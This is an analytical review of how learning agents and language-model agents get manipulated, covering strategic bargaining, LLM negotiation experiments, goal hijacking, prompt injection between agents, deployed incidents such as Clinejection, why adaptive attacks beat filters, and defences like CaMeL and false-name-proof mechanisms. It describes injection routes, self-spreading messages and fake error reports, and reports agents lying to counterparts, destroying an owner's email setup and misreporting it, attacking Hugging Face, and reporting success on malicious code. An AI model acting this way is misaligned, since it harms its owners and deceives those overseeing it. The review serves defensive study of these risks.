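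In a simulation based on travel choices in London, with incentives between £0 and £0.90, travellers who feigned preferences lost more than they gained, but they came out ahead when the regulator accepted those preferences immediately. This is consistent with the work of Gan and colleagues, who deliberately ignored losses during the learning phase because they expected many profitable rounds to follow. Araldo and colleagues also assume that a liar sticks to one set of false preferences. Someone who drove for a month and then cycled as much as they liked until the regulator noticed might do better. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) considers a follower who plans ahead, and proves that the leader cannot avoid a certain amount of regret even when a budget limits how far the follower departs from honest responses.

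### Buyers who refuse good prices

Buyers can also exploit sellers who learn. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) considers a website that sells advertising space to the same advertiser thousands of times. Each time, the website names a price and the advertiser accepts or refuses.

Suppose each advertisement is worth 80 cents to the buyer. A seller who sets prices with a no-regret algorithm ends up charging close to 80 cents if the buyer accepts every price below that, but only about 10 cents if the buyer refuses everything above 10 cents. The buyer then gains about 70 cents a round. The seller still has almost no regret, because no fixed price would have earned more given those refusals, and a better algorithm would only reach the low price sooner.

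Amin and colleagues therefore measure strategic regret, the gap between the seller's revenue and what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. This gap is about 70 cents a round in the example. They point out that policy regret, which allows for an opponent's reactions, also misses this loss. A buyer who always refuses prices above 10 cents isn't reacting to anything the seller did earlier.

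Whether the trick works depends on the buyer's patience. In one algorithm that Amin and colleagues analyse, the seller starts at $1, cuts the price by a fixed percentage after each refusal and keeps it constant after each purchase. In a long game with 1% cuts, a buyer who values the item at 80 cents does best by starting to buy at the following prices.

| Value of a purchase next round, relative to one now | Price at which the buyer starts buying |
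|---|---|
| 50% | 79 cents |
| 99% | 40 cents |
| 99.9% | 7 cents |

Amin and colleagues proved that every pricing algorithm has this weakness to some degree. If the buyer is perfectly patient, the seller's strategic regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds under any algorithm. They argue that advertisers are often impatient. For example, an advertisement for a film is nearly worthless long after the film's release. A seller who meets a new buyer each time avoids this problem, since a buyer who never returns gains nothing by refusing a good price.

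### Splitting the gains from a trade

In bargaining, both sides may hide what they want. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who can get a bag of rice elsewhere for $2 and a seller who can sell it elsewhere for $1. Any price in between benefits both. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. At a price of p dollars, this product is (2 − p) × (p − 1), which is highest at $1.50.

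If a mediator applies this formula to the limits the two sides state, both have a reason to lie. A buyer who claims a limit of $1.60 brings the price down to $1.30. If the seller also lies and claims $1.40, the price returns to $1.50. If the seller claims $1.70 instead, there is no deal, and each side loses the 50 cents it would have gained.

People can also misrepresent how they feel about risk. Suppose two people divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. One values money in proportion to the amount, and the other values it by its square root, so each extra dollar matters less. The Nash solution gives the second person only $33.33. By claiming to value money in proportion too, that person gets $50. In 1979 the economists Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed that when there is a single good to divide, each side does best by claiming this, whatever the other claims. The result is an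 equal split, which a mediator could have chosen without asking about their preferences. With several goods, the outcome can still reflect what people want. Joel Sobel showed in 1981 that even when everyone distorts their preferences, the possible outcomes include those they would reach by trading at market prices with equal budgets.

When a buyer and a seller each know only their own price limit, neither may be sure that a trade is worthwhile. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that in this situation, without outside money, no rules a mediator sets can together guarantee that trade happens whenever it would benefit both, that nobody gains by lying, and that nobody loses by taking part.

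For example, suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1. The two sides submit offers at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least the seller's. In a well-known equilibrium of this game, a buyer with a limit of 80 cents offers about 62 cents, and a seller with a limit of 60 cents asks for 65. They don't trade, although a deal would have gained them 20 cents in total. In this equilibrium, the two sides trade only if the buyer's limit is at least 25 cents above the seller's.

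Language models miss deals in a similar way. In one negotiation from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), GPT-5.1 was the buyer and Claude Sonnet 5 the seller, and each knew only its own price limit. The seller falsely claimed that a price of 25 was below its cost. It then rejected a final offer of 26, which would have given it a gain of 3.6 and the buyer a gain of 0.6.

### Language models as negotiators

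Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested whether private information helps language models in bargaining. Five models each bargained against copies of themselves over ten cheap goods, with up to six rounds of simultaneous offers and messages. Each model played 80 negotiations under each of four conditions, which varied who knew the other side's price limit. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, and a fixed price between the two ranges of limits would have suited everyone, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply. The models reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time.

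When an informed agent bargained with an uninformed one, the uninformed agent got most of the gains with every model, although theory predicts the reverse. Uninformed buyers got 58% to 70% of the gains, and uninformed sellers got 62% to 68%. In about two-thirds of cases, the uninformed agent opened with an offer beyond the other side's true limit, and the informed agent then conceded too much. The informed agents tried to mislead, but their claims didn't get them a better price. A judge model scored their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 out of 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

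*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in negotiations over several issues at once. Models worked out the other side's preferences early and accurately but didn't reliably use them to get better terms, and the opening offers largely determined the result. Deception has worked better in other settings. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), letting buyers use a deceptive strategy raised their deal rate by 10.6 percentage points and generally improved their scores. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models invented rival offers.

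Training for profit can make models more dishonest and more effective. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its own share of the gains. As a buyer facing an uninformed seller, it moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available gains, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. One version trained as a seller got an average price above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. A buyer and seller trained together closed fewer deals than before. The researchers did not train larger models or models that reason before answering, which might behave differently.

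### Stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested negotiators of unequal ability with real goods. For a week, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. Anthropic ran four parallel markets, but the employees carried out the trades from only one, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the four markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

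For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. People didn't notice the difference. They rated the fairness of both models' deals almost at the middle of the scale, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Anthropic did not test whether Opus gained by misrepresenting preferences, so Opus may just have haggled better.

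Simulations in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that people with weaker agents lost money to people with stronger ones, and *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found exploitative patterns even among leading models. However, the more capable model does not always win. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The two sides agreed on a quantity and a payment for a product, and only the buyer knew how much demand there was for it. One seller conceded 35.2% of the gains to a weaker OpenAI buyer and 37.9% to a stronger one. But the most capable model in Alibaba's Qwen series kept only 27% when selling to leading models from the other two companies.

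More capable models were less likely to accept deals that lost them money. In the weakest group of models, one side accepted a losing contract in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% in the middle group and none in the strongest.

The instructions people write for their agents also affect the results. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 278 participants wrote prompts for agents that then held 180,098 negotiations. Agents with friendly, sympathetic prompts did better overall because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points per deal than others. Assertive agents got better terms but ended more negotiations without a deal. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one agent told to use ruthless tactics, which did poorly because others kept walking away. The overall winner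 prepared thoroughly before each negotiation, setting its goals and the point at which it would walk away.

One of the best agents at claiming value used prompt injection. It sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction to write down their planned offers, then used that information to bargain. It ranked in the bottom 12% for opponents' satisfaction, which hurt its overall ranking. A firm that never expects to meet the same opponent again might not care about that opponent's satisfaction.

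### What bargaining theory covers

Manheim's claim that existing research does not address these failures is too strong when applied to private preferences. A policy can make honesty the best choice for every type of attacker on a known list, and Amin and colleagues show how impatient a buyer must be for a seller to learn safely. A designer who has an exact list of types or an estimate of the buyer's patience can build a learner that meets these conditions. The theory also sets limits that no rule can overcome.

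But this protection depends on planning for deception, which many learners don't do. A defender who treats every attack as honest doesn't get it, and neither does a seller who runs an ordinary no-regret algorithm. The language models in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment were in between, since uninformed agents tended to trust false claims but still held out for good prices. Mechanism designers instead look for strategyproof rules, under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, so the learner has less need to detect lies.

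Bargaining theory also assumes that both sides know their own interests and act on them. In *Who Should Know What?*, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, even though it knew its own limit. Checking each deal against the agent's limit would catch that mistake, but only if the limit is right. Suppose someone changes the rice seller's recorded limit from $1 to $0.50. The seller then honestly reports the altered limit, the Nash solution sets a price of $1.25 instead of $1.50, and the owner loses half the gain. The deal passes the check, and rewarding honesty would not help because nobody has misreported a preference.

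## Changing what an agent pursues (goal hijacking)

An attacker who hijacks an agent's goal changes the agent or the system it depends on. For example, someone who lowers the rice seller's recorded minimum price gets a better price without deceiving anyone in the negotiation. Manheim notes that breaking into an insecure computer may take much less effort than fooling the agent that runs on it.

Suppose a purchasing agent scores suppliers by quality minus price. Supplier A has a quality of 8 and charges 5, so it scores 3. Supplier B has a quality of 6 and also charges 5, so it scores 1. An attacker who wants B to get the order has three options, which follow Manheim's three models:

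- Alter the reward by adding 3 points to any order from B, which then scores 4.
- Intercept the output by letting the agent choose A and changing the name on the order to B.
- Alter the stored data by raising B's recorded quality from 6 to 9, which also gives B a score of 4.

The owner loses 2 points on every order in all three cases, and low regret doesn't prevent this. After 100 orders the owner is 200 points worse off, but the agent with the altered reward has no regret, because B was the best choice every time under that reward.

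One way to tell hijacking from spoofing is to give the agent the true facts and see whether it changes course. The agent with false records goes back to A. It was pursuing its owner's goal based on false beliefs, so the attack worked as spoofing even though the attacker had to break in. The agent with the altered reward already knows the true quality and price, and still chooses B. If the attacker intercepts the output, the agent chose A all along, and only comparing its choices with the orders sent would reveal the problem.

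Stored data can also define the goal. If the owner trains the agent on past orders labelled "good" or "bad", an attacker who relabels B's bad orders as "good" changes what the agent learns to aim for. Manheim cites an attack by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert in which changing a limited number of training labels severely damaged a classifier. He also warns that the effects of a small change to a reward function may not appear until the system is in use.

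### Persuasion and peer pressure

An attacker can also change a language model's aim by talking to it. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one of them had hidden instructions to spread a cause. In one run the cause was the welfare of whales, and the agents were copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. Several dropped their coding tasks, began writing software to interpret whale calls and planned to contact marine biologists, though they had no email. Giving them the true facts would not have brought them back to their tasks, because the case for protecting whales doesn't depend on a false claim. This was hijacking even if nobody lied, because the agents abandoned the work their owner wanted.

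Another message in the same study got agents to delete files from a user's home directory by claiming that a previous user had left them there. An agent that believes this is still trying to keep its owner's computer tidy and would stop if it knew the truth, so the false claim is spoofing. The message also told agents to pass it on to others, which served none of the owner's purposes.

An agent can change its mind without having been hijacked. If the purchasing agent learns that a product is dangerous and cancels the order, most owners would be glad. A useful test is whether the owner would approve of the change if they knew what the agent knows. This doesn't settle every case, since an owner may want something harmful that the model's developer has trained it to refuse.

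Agents can also take on an aim because their peers hold it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that, in populations of 50, agents that behaved acceptably when questioned alone could switch to the opposite position once the researchers added enough agents that never changed their opinion. The agents that switched kept their new position after the researchers removed the stubborn ones.

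A manipulator can also sway a single agent by inventing peer opinions. This is spoofing, because the agent wrongly believes that most others agree. In a population, agents copy the opinion and count each other's copies as support, so the majority soon becomes real and an accurate poll would no longer change their minds. The manipulator has then hijacked the group, even if it began with false evidence.

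In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents attacked Hugging Face without an outsider's prompting. Anderson reports that they justified continuing the attack by noting that their peers were doing the same. He cautions that agents probably found the hidden message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much their peers changed them.

### Instructions and data in one text

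In an ordinary purchasing program, the scoring formula is code and the suppliers' descriptions are data, so nothing a supplier writes can alter the formula. A language model lacks this separation, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining prompt injection*, because it reads the formula and the descriptions in one stream of text. Developers can train models to give some sources priority over others, but an attacker can still look for wording that overrides this trained preference.

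Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the agent. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts text in a web page, document or email that the agent will read while working for someone else. The shopping agents that gave all their payments to one business were following text of this kind.

An assistant's goal is also less fixed than a scoring formula, because the assistant is supposed to do what its owner wants and learns this from messages and clicks. A forged request therefore gives it false evidence about what the owner wants, and also a new goal. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case that involves no persuasive text. Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, runs one of nine built-in tasks when its user clicks, but the security firm Manifold Security found that it did not check whether the click was real. Another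 browser extension could forge a click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this happened silently.

It makes sense to count forged requests as hijacking, since the agent carries out the forger's task. Their remedy, checking where the request came from, is simpler than the remedy for persuasion.

Checking identities would not have been enough in the two-week experiment by Shapira and colleagues, because many of the people the agents obeyed never claimed to be their owners. The agents carried out most requests that did not look harmful. One researcher told an agent that time was short, and the agent sent a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to the researcher, followed by the contents of nine. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but when asked for the full email, it sent it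 with the number, bank details and medical information included.

The agent that gave away the email list also destroyed part of its owner's email setup to protect a secret that a non-owner had told it. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the server. These agents needed both a way to recognise their owner and a rule about whose requests to serve. The study shows that such failures happen but not how often, and it went against the software makers' advice not to let untrusted people contact the agents.

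### How an attack moves between agents

Injected text can travel through a group of agents in three main ways. An agent that reads a hostile web page may pass the text on in a message, which the next agent treats as a report from a fellow agent. It may save the text to shared memory, where other agents later read it without knowing it came from an outside source. Or it may ask an agent with more permissions to do something the attacker could not do directly. Security researchers call the agent with more permissions a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

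In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) combined the first and last of these. Orchestrators often choose which agent acts next based on progress and error reports. The researchers planted false error reports in web pages and files that made running the attacker's program look like a necessary step in the user's task. An agent read one of these reports and passed it to the orchestrator, which told another agent to run the program.

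The attack worked between 45% and 64% of the time on average across five configurations of three open-source frameworks, while established prompt injections worked at most 1% of the time. Systems using GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user asked for it outright, but they ran it in 58% to 90% of trials when given the false error report, depending on the configuration.

Much of this was spoofing by the test of true facts. The orchestrator was still trying to open the page its user had asked for, and would have had no reason to run the program if it had known the error was false. The request seemed to serve the user's own goal, which also helps explain why the attack got past models that refused direct requests for harmful code.

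Refusals by individual agents didn't reliably protect the group either. In one run, an agent refused to write malicious code, a second wrote some with a warning not to execute it, and a third executed it. In other runs, the coding agent noted that the code was malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to go ahead. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

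*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measured a wider range of attacks on a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. An orchestrator coordinated agents that retrieved documents, wrote code, analysed results, checked compliance and produced the output. Paul and Nandy sent 50 messages through each of 14 attack routes, and counted an attempt as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role. At first, the agents' only protection was written instructions to refuse unauthorised requests.

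They then added four defences. Agents signed their messages cryptographically and recorded where the contents came from. A filter checked text entering or leaving each agent. Access controls limited each agent to the tools its role required, and a monitor looked for unusual patterns of communication.

| Route of attack | Success with written instructions only | Success with the best single defence | Success with all four |
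|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 8.4% (filter) | 3.8% |
| Documents and tool results | 43% | 9.5% (filter) | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% (signatures) | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 4.5% (monitor) | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the defences together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The last column, weighted by the number of routes in each category, averages 3.2%, so one of these figures must be wrong or calculated differently. The reduction is large either way. The starting rates are on the high side because Paul and Nandy tested three models from 2024 and used the highest of the three rates for each route.

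The result for signatures is harder to accept. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but a hijacked agent can sign its messages too. Paul and Nandy's own description of attacks between agents includes a compromised agent that puts instructions in its output. Signatures should stop outsiders from forging messages, but stopping this attack also requires a rule about what the recipient may do with text that originally came from an untrusted source. The record of where the contents came from could support such a rule, but the recipient would have to enforce it.

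### Attacks on deployed agents

In December 2025 the makers of Cline, an open-source coding tool, added an AI agent to sort the problem reports posted on its GitHub page. The security researcher adnanthekhan showed in *Clinejection* that, until 9 February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could have exploited this agent through prompt injection. The agent had broad permissions even though it read text from strangers.

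On 17 February, somebody used a stolen publishing token, a credential for releasing software, to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the version was available for about eight hours, and its only change was to install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. Cline says no malicious code reached users. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account from the blog grith.ai, which puts downloads at about 4,000 and traces the stolen token to an instruction in the title of a problem report. If that is right, the attacker got the token before Cline closed the hole, and it still worked eight days later, so removing the hijacked agent was not enough to revoke the access it had leaked.

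Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make any visiting agent send cryptocurrency payments.

Some attacks go through the software that agents rely on. In March 2026, a compromised version of LiteLLM, which passes requests from agents to language models, was available for three hours, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times. It came with an autonomous attack bot. An attacker in that position could also alter what the models receive and return, as in Manheim's model of intercepted outputs. *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, a Help Net Security article on OWASP's annual report, describes this case. OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, mostly listed plausible threats in its 2025 report but could draw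 on recorded vulnerabilities and breaches in 2026.

### When a hijacked aim spreads

A hijacked agent that recruits others can turn a small attack into a large one. Suppose each hijacked agent contacts five others and 30% of them adopt its aim. Each creates 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 more, so one hijacked agent grows to about 171 on average after ten rounds of recruitment. If only 10% adopt the aim, each creates 0.5 more, and one hijacked agent leads to one further hijacking on average before the spread dies out.

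The aim keeps spreading only if the number of contacts multiplied by the adoption rate is above 1. Even when this product is 1.5, an outbreak that starts with one agent has about a 32% chance of dying out by luck, and growth slows once most agents have adopted the aim. A defence need not protect every agent, because making just over a third of them immune brings the product from 1.5 to below 1.

In early work from 2024, summarised by Triedman and colleagues, Lee and Tiwari used self-copying injections to make systems running GPT-4o take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. Cohen and colleagues spread an injection through simulated email assistants that retrieve old messages when they write new ones. Its success depended on the model and the retrieval settings.

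Papadopoulos and colleagues studied attacks in which agents had to persuade each other. This is harder for the attacker than some of the earlier attacks, in which the software automatically copied incoming text word for word into shared memory. Besides the coding project, the researchers tested chains of brief meetings in which two agents exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history. A message could survive only if the new agent saved it to a file. A language model wrote the messages and improved them over many rounds by keeping the versions that spread best.

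The most effective of these messages spread steadily. When a message instructed agents to take an action, 55% of attempts to pass it on succeeded if the agent had saved it in a file that the system loads as standing instructions. If the agent had saved it in an ordinary file, the rate was 17%, mostly because the agent never mentioned it at the next meeting. By the same arithmetic as before, a message saved in standing instructions spreads if each agent meets two others, while one saved in an ordinary file spreads only if each agent meets six. Letting agents edit their own standing instructions therefore makes it much easier for these messages to spread.

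Messages that promoted a belief often changed as agents passed them on. A call for AI rights turned into a general promise that agents would take each other seriously, and praise for American technology became a remark about the computer's operating system. A message can therefore keep spreading while losing the belief the attacker wanted to promote. Instructions to copy the text exactly reduced this problem for the attacker.

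Resistance varied between models, and more capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the action messages even when the researchers put them in its standing instructions, and warned the other agent instead. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In the coding project, however, GPT-5.4 and both Claude models resisted a message that called for AI supremacy and spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents.

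A short warning about ideas that spread themselves stopped transmission in the chains, even after the researchers tried to evolve messages that could overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded the hijacked agent to remove the message. Giving agents a task also helped, mainly because the agents forgot to pass the message on. When the researchers built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the messages that relied on persuasion failed to spread through posts. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts but no sign of a very successful one.

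*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) also found limited spread in a group chat. In one case, an injection got an agent to reveal a secret, but the two other agents did not repeat it.

Comparing the 2024 and 2026 results can't show how much models have improved, because the results measure different things. Harmful actions and recruitment are separate outcomes, and forwarding text automatically is easier than persuading an agent to do it. The newer evidence does show that persuasion alone is a weak way to take over a large network when its agents have been warned.

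Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that spread between AIs in use is the most plausible near-term way for them to become consistently misaligned, and that most companies' risk reports don't deal with it properly. Its disagreement with Papadopoulos and colleagues is partly about the future. They call today's risk limited but expect recruitment to become more useful to attackers as companies give special permissions to agents that outsiders can reach only through other agents. Their tests were also short, and the agents began with almost no history.

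Anderson suggests that one harmful text in a code repository or website that many agents read could change all of them without any agent contacting another. The threshold doesn't account for this. If each of 1,000 agents has a 10% chance of adopting the aim, the text hijacks about 100 of them at once. Anderson also notes that subtle associations in ordinary text can shift agents' dispositions, and these are much harder to filter than an open appeal.

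### Why filters fail against attackers who adapt

A filter tries to recognise injected instructions and block them. Developers usually test it on a fixed collection of attacks, but a real attacker can see what gets blocked and try something else. Paul and Nandy refined their messages against the agents' written instructions but not against the four defences, so the 4.2% figure probably understates how often a determined attacker would succeed. They cite Maloyan and Namiot, who reviewed 78 studies and reported that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against leading defences. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported that they had broken twelve published defences, most with success rates above 90%. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of the twelve.

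Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 4.2% chance of success, an attacker who makes fifty independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, one injection failed in all five trials when the attacker sent it once, but worked in three of five when the attacker could repeat it up to fifteen times.

A stricter filter blocks more harmless messages. Paul and Nandy's filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text. If that rate applies separately to each of the 15 messages in a typical job, about 29% of harmless jobs will trigger at least one false alarm. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, June 2026) reported that OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

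### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Developers can instead design a system in which it matters less whether the model recognises an attack. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send some meeting minutes to the address in Bob's latest email. CaMeL handles the request in three steps:

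1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find Bob's latest email, extract the address and send the minutes there.
2. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from. Before it sends anything, it checks the owner's rules, for example that minutes may go only to people who attended the meeting.

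An instruction in the email to delete files has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files and the model reading the email cannot add one. CaMeL therefore prevents the attacker from choosing a new task, but it still allows some spoofing within the user's task, such as supplying a false address. The rule about who may receive the minutes limits what the attacker can do with a false address.

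The same design would block the false error reports that Triedman and colleagues used, unless the original program included running files from the web. But it would also limit how the assistant could respond to a genuine error, and Triedman and colleagues point out that multi-agent systems get much of their value from adapting to what they find. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that handle untrusted text, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

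Preventing outside text from determining an agent's actions interferes with some tasks more than others. An assistant can summarise a web page without letting the text determine what it does next. But if a user says "do whatever my colleague's email asks", the assistant has to take its actions from the email, and the owner must decide which of them to allow. If the rules are strict, the assistant will interrupt the work to ask for approval, and people who are asked too often may start approving requests without looking.

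Limiting an agent's permissions is a simpler measure that would have suited Cline. An agent that sorts problem reports needs to read and label them, but it doesn't need access that could lead to a publishing token. In Paul and Nandy's tests, access controls stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool. But access controls alone lowered the success rate of attacks through documents and tool results only from 43% to 34%, because a hijacked agent can still misuse the tools it is allowed to use.

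CaMeL meets the standard for addressing a failure better than a filter does, because it gives conditions under which injected text cannot determine an agent's actions. The guarantee comes from computer security and needs no assumption about what the attacker wants, but it requires an owner who controls the whole system. When an agent deals with other people's agents, its owner usually can't check how those agents handle untrusted text or whether somebody has changed their goals.

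## What mechanism design assumes about the participants

Mechanism designers start from a desired outcome and look for rules under which self-interested participants will bring it about. These rules, called a mechanism, turn the participants' reports, such as bids, votes or ratings, into a decision, sometimes with payments. The defender in the guard example had to plan for an attacker who feigned his preferences, whereas a mechanism designer tries to choose rules under which participants gain nothing by feigning theirs.

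Suppose five agents have to agree on the temperature of a shared machine room. Their ideal temperatures are 10, 12, 14, 20 and 24°C, and each wants the result as close as possible to its own ideal. If the temperature is set to the mean of their reports, honest reports give 16°C. The agent that wants 24°C can report 64°C instead, which raises the total from 80 to 120 and the mean to 24°C. The others can exaggerate in reply, and soon nobody can learn much about the agents' real ideals from their reports.

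If the rule is to take the median, honest reports give 14. The agent that wants 24 can't raise the result by reporting 64, because 14 is still the middle value. It can move the median only by reporting less than 14, which pushes the result further from 24. The agents that want 10 and 12 can move it only by reporting more than 14, which also pushes the result away from what they want, and the agent that wants 14 already has it. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report.

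The median is strategyproof because each agent has one ideal point and likes results less the further they are from it. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) explain in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that without such a restriction, when voters may rank three or more options in any order, strategyproof rules can do little more than follow one randomly chosen voter or hold a majority vote between two randomly chosen options.

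A designer who can use payments has more options. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at 100 and faces a rival bid of 60 pays 60 if she bids anything above 60. She can't gain by bidding something other than 100, because a lower bid could only lose her the item at a price below 100, and a higher bid could only win it at a price above 100.

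According to the revelation principle, a designer loses nothing by considering only rules that reward honesty. Take a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. In equilibrium, each bids half of what the item is worth to them. The designer can build this halving into the rules by asking bidders for their values and charging the highest bidder half of the value they report. A bidder who values the item at 80 now reports 80 and, if they win, pays 40, as before. The same construction works for other mechanisms. The designer asks for everyone's preferences and then carries out the strategy each participant would have chosen. Honesty is only an equilibrium in this example, because each bidder's reason to be honest depends on the other being honest too. To get a strategyproof rule this way, the designer has to start from one where each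 participant's strategy is best whatever the others do.

Whether mechanism design solves manipulation depends on many assumptions about the participants and the designer. If they hold, the designer can always choose rules that reward honesty, and a learner doesn't need to work out who is lying.

### One name per participant

The agent that wants 24 can invent three more participants who also want 24. The eight reports are then 10, 12, 14, 20, 24, 24, 24 and 24, and the median, halfway between the middle two, is 22. A fourth fake participant raises the median to 24. The rule still gives nobody a reason to misreport a number, but it does not protect against fake participants, a manipulation known as a Sybil attack.

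Bidders can also gain from using false names in auctions. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to several items. It allocates the items to maximize the total of the winning bids, and charges each winner the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) showed that a bidder can exploit this payment rule by bidding under two names.

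Suppose a rival values a pair of items at 10 and has no use for one alone. A second bidder values the pair at 9. If she bids honestly, the rival wins and pays 9. Instead she enters under two names and bids 11 for one item under each. Her two bids total 22, so both names win. The auctioneer calculates the first name's payment as follows:

1. Without the first name, the best allocation would give the second name its item, for a value of 11. Giving the rival the pair would yield only 10.
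2. With the first name present, the other participants still get a total value of 11, all of it from the second name.
3. The first name has therefore cost the others 11 − 11 = 0, and pays nothing.

The same calculation gives 0 for the second name. She gets the pair for free, the seller loses 9, and the items go to the person who values them less. Her exaggeration matters because each name's bid lowers the other name's price. If she had bid 8 under each name, each would have paid 10 − 8 = 2. The trick carries some risk. If two other bidders each offered 10 for one item, she would pay 20 for a pair she values at 9.

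A bidder can gain by splitting his bid between two names, even without exaggerating his values. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, a bidder values each of two items at 7 and faces a rival who values the pair at 12. He pays 12 for both items if he bids under one name, but only 10 (5 for each) if he uses two names and bids his true value of 7 for one item under each.

A better payment rule cannot fully solve this. An auction is false-name-proof if nobody gains by misreporting or by using extra names, and efficient if the items always go where their total value is highest. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for combinations of items is both. Their proof works with these numbers:

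1. Ann values item A at 10, Bob values item B at 10, and a rival values the pair at 11. An efficient auction gives Ann and Bob their items. Ann would still have won if she had valued A at slightly over 1, so the auction can't charge her more than that, or she would claim the lower value. The same applies to Bob, so together they pay just over 2.
2. Carol values each item at 10 and the pair at 20, and faces the same rival. She could pose as Ann and Bob, so the auction can't charge her more than just over 2 under her own name.
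3. Dan values each item at 5 and the pair at 10, so the rival should win. But Dan can claim to have Carol's values and get the pair for just over 2, so honesty is not his best strategy.

### What protection against false names costs

The simplest false-name-proof auction sells everything as one bundle to the highest bidder, at the price of the second-highest bid. Bidding under an extra name can then only raise the price the bidder pays. But if ten bidders each want a different item and value it at 10, one of them gets all ten items, and the auction creates a total value of 10 instead of 100.

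Yokoo's Minimal Bundle mechanism improves on this by giving the winner only the items it wants and offering the rest to the next-highest bidders. All ten would then get their items. But if an eleventh bidder wants the whole set and values it at 11, that bidder wins everything and the other ten get nothing. Conitzer and Yokoo report that, under certain conditions, no false-name-proof auction has a much better worst case than selling everything as one bundle.

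Guarding against false names limits voting even more. With two options, the best false-name-proof rule is to choose an option if every vote is for it and otherwise toss a coin. If 100 people prefer one option and one person prefers the other, each option wins half the time.

A designer can do better if false names cost something. Suppose an option that leads by one vote wins with 51% probability, one that leads by two wins with 52%, and so on up to certainty at 50 votes. An extra vote then raises a voter's chance of success by at most one percentage point, so a voter who values success at $100 will pay no more than $1 for each false name. The drawback is that an option that leads by 25 votes still loses a quarter of the time.

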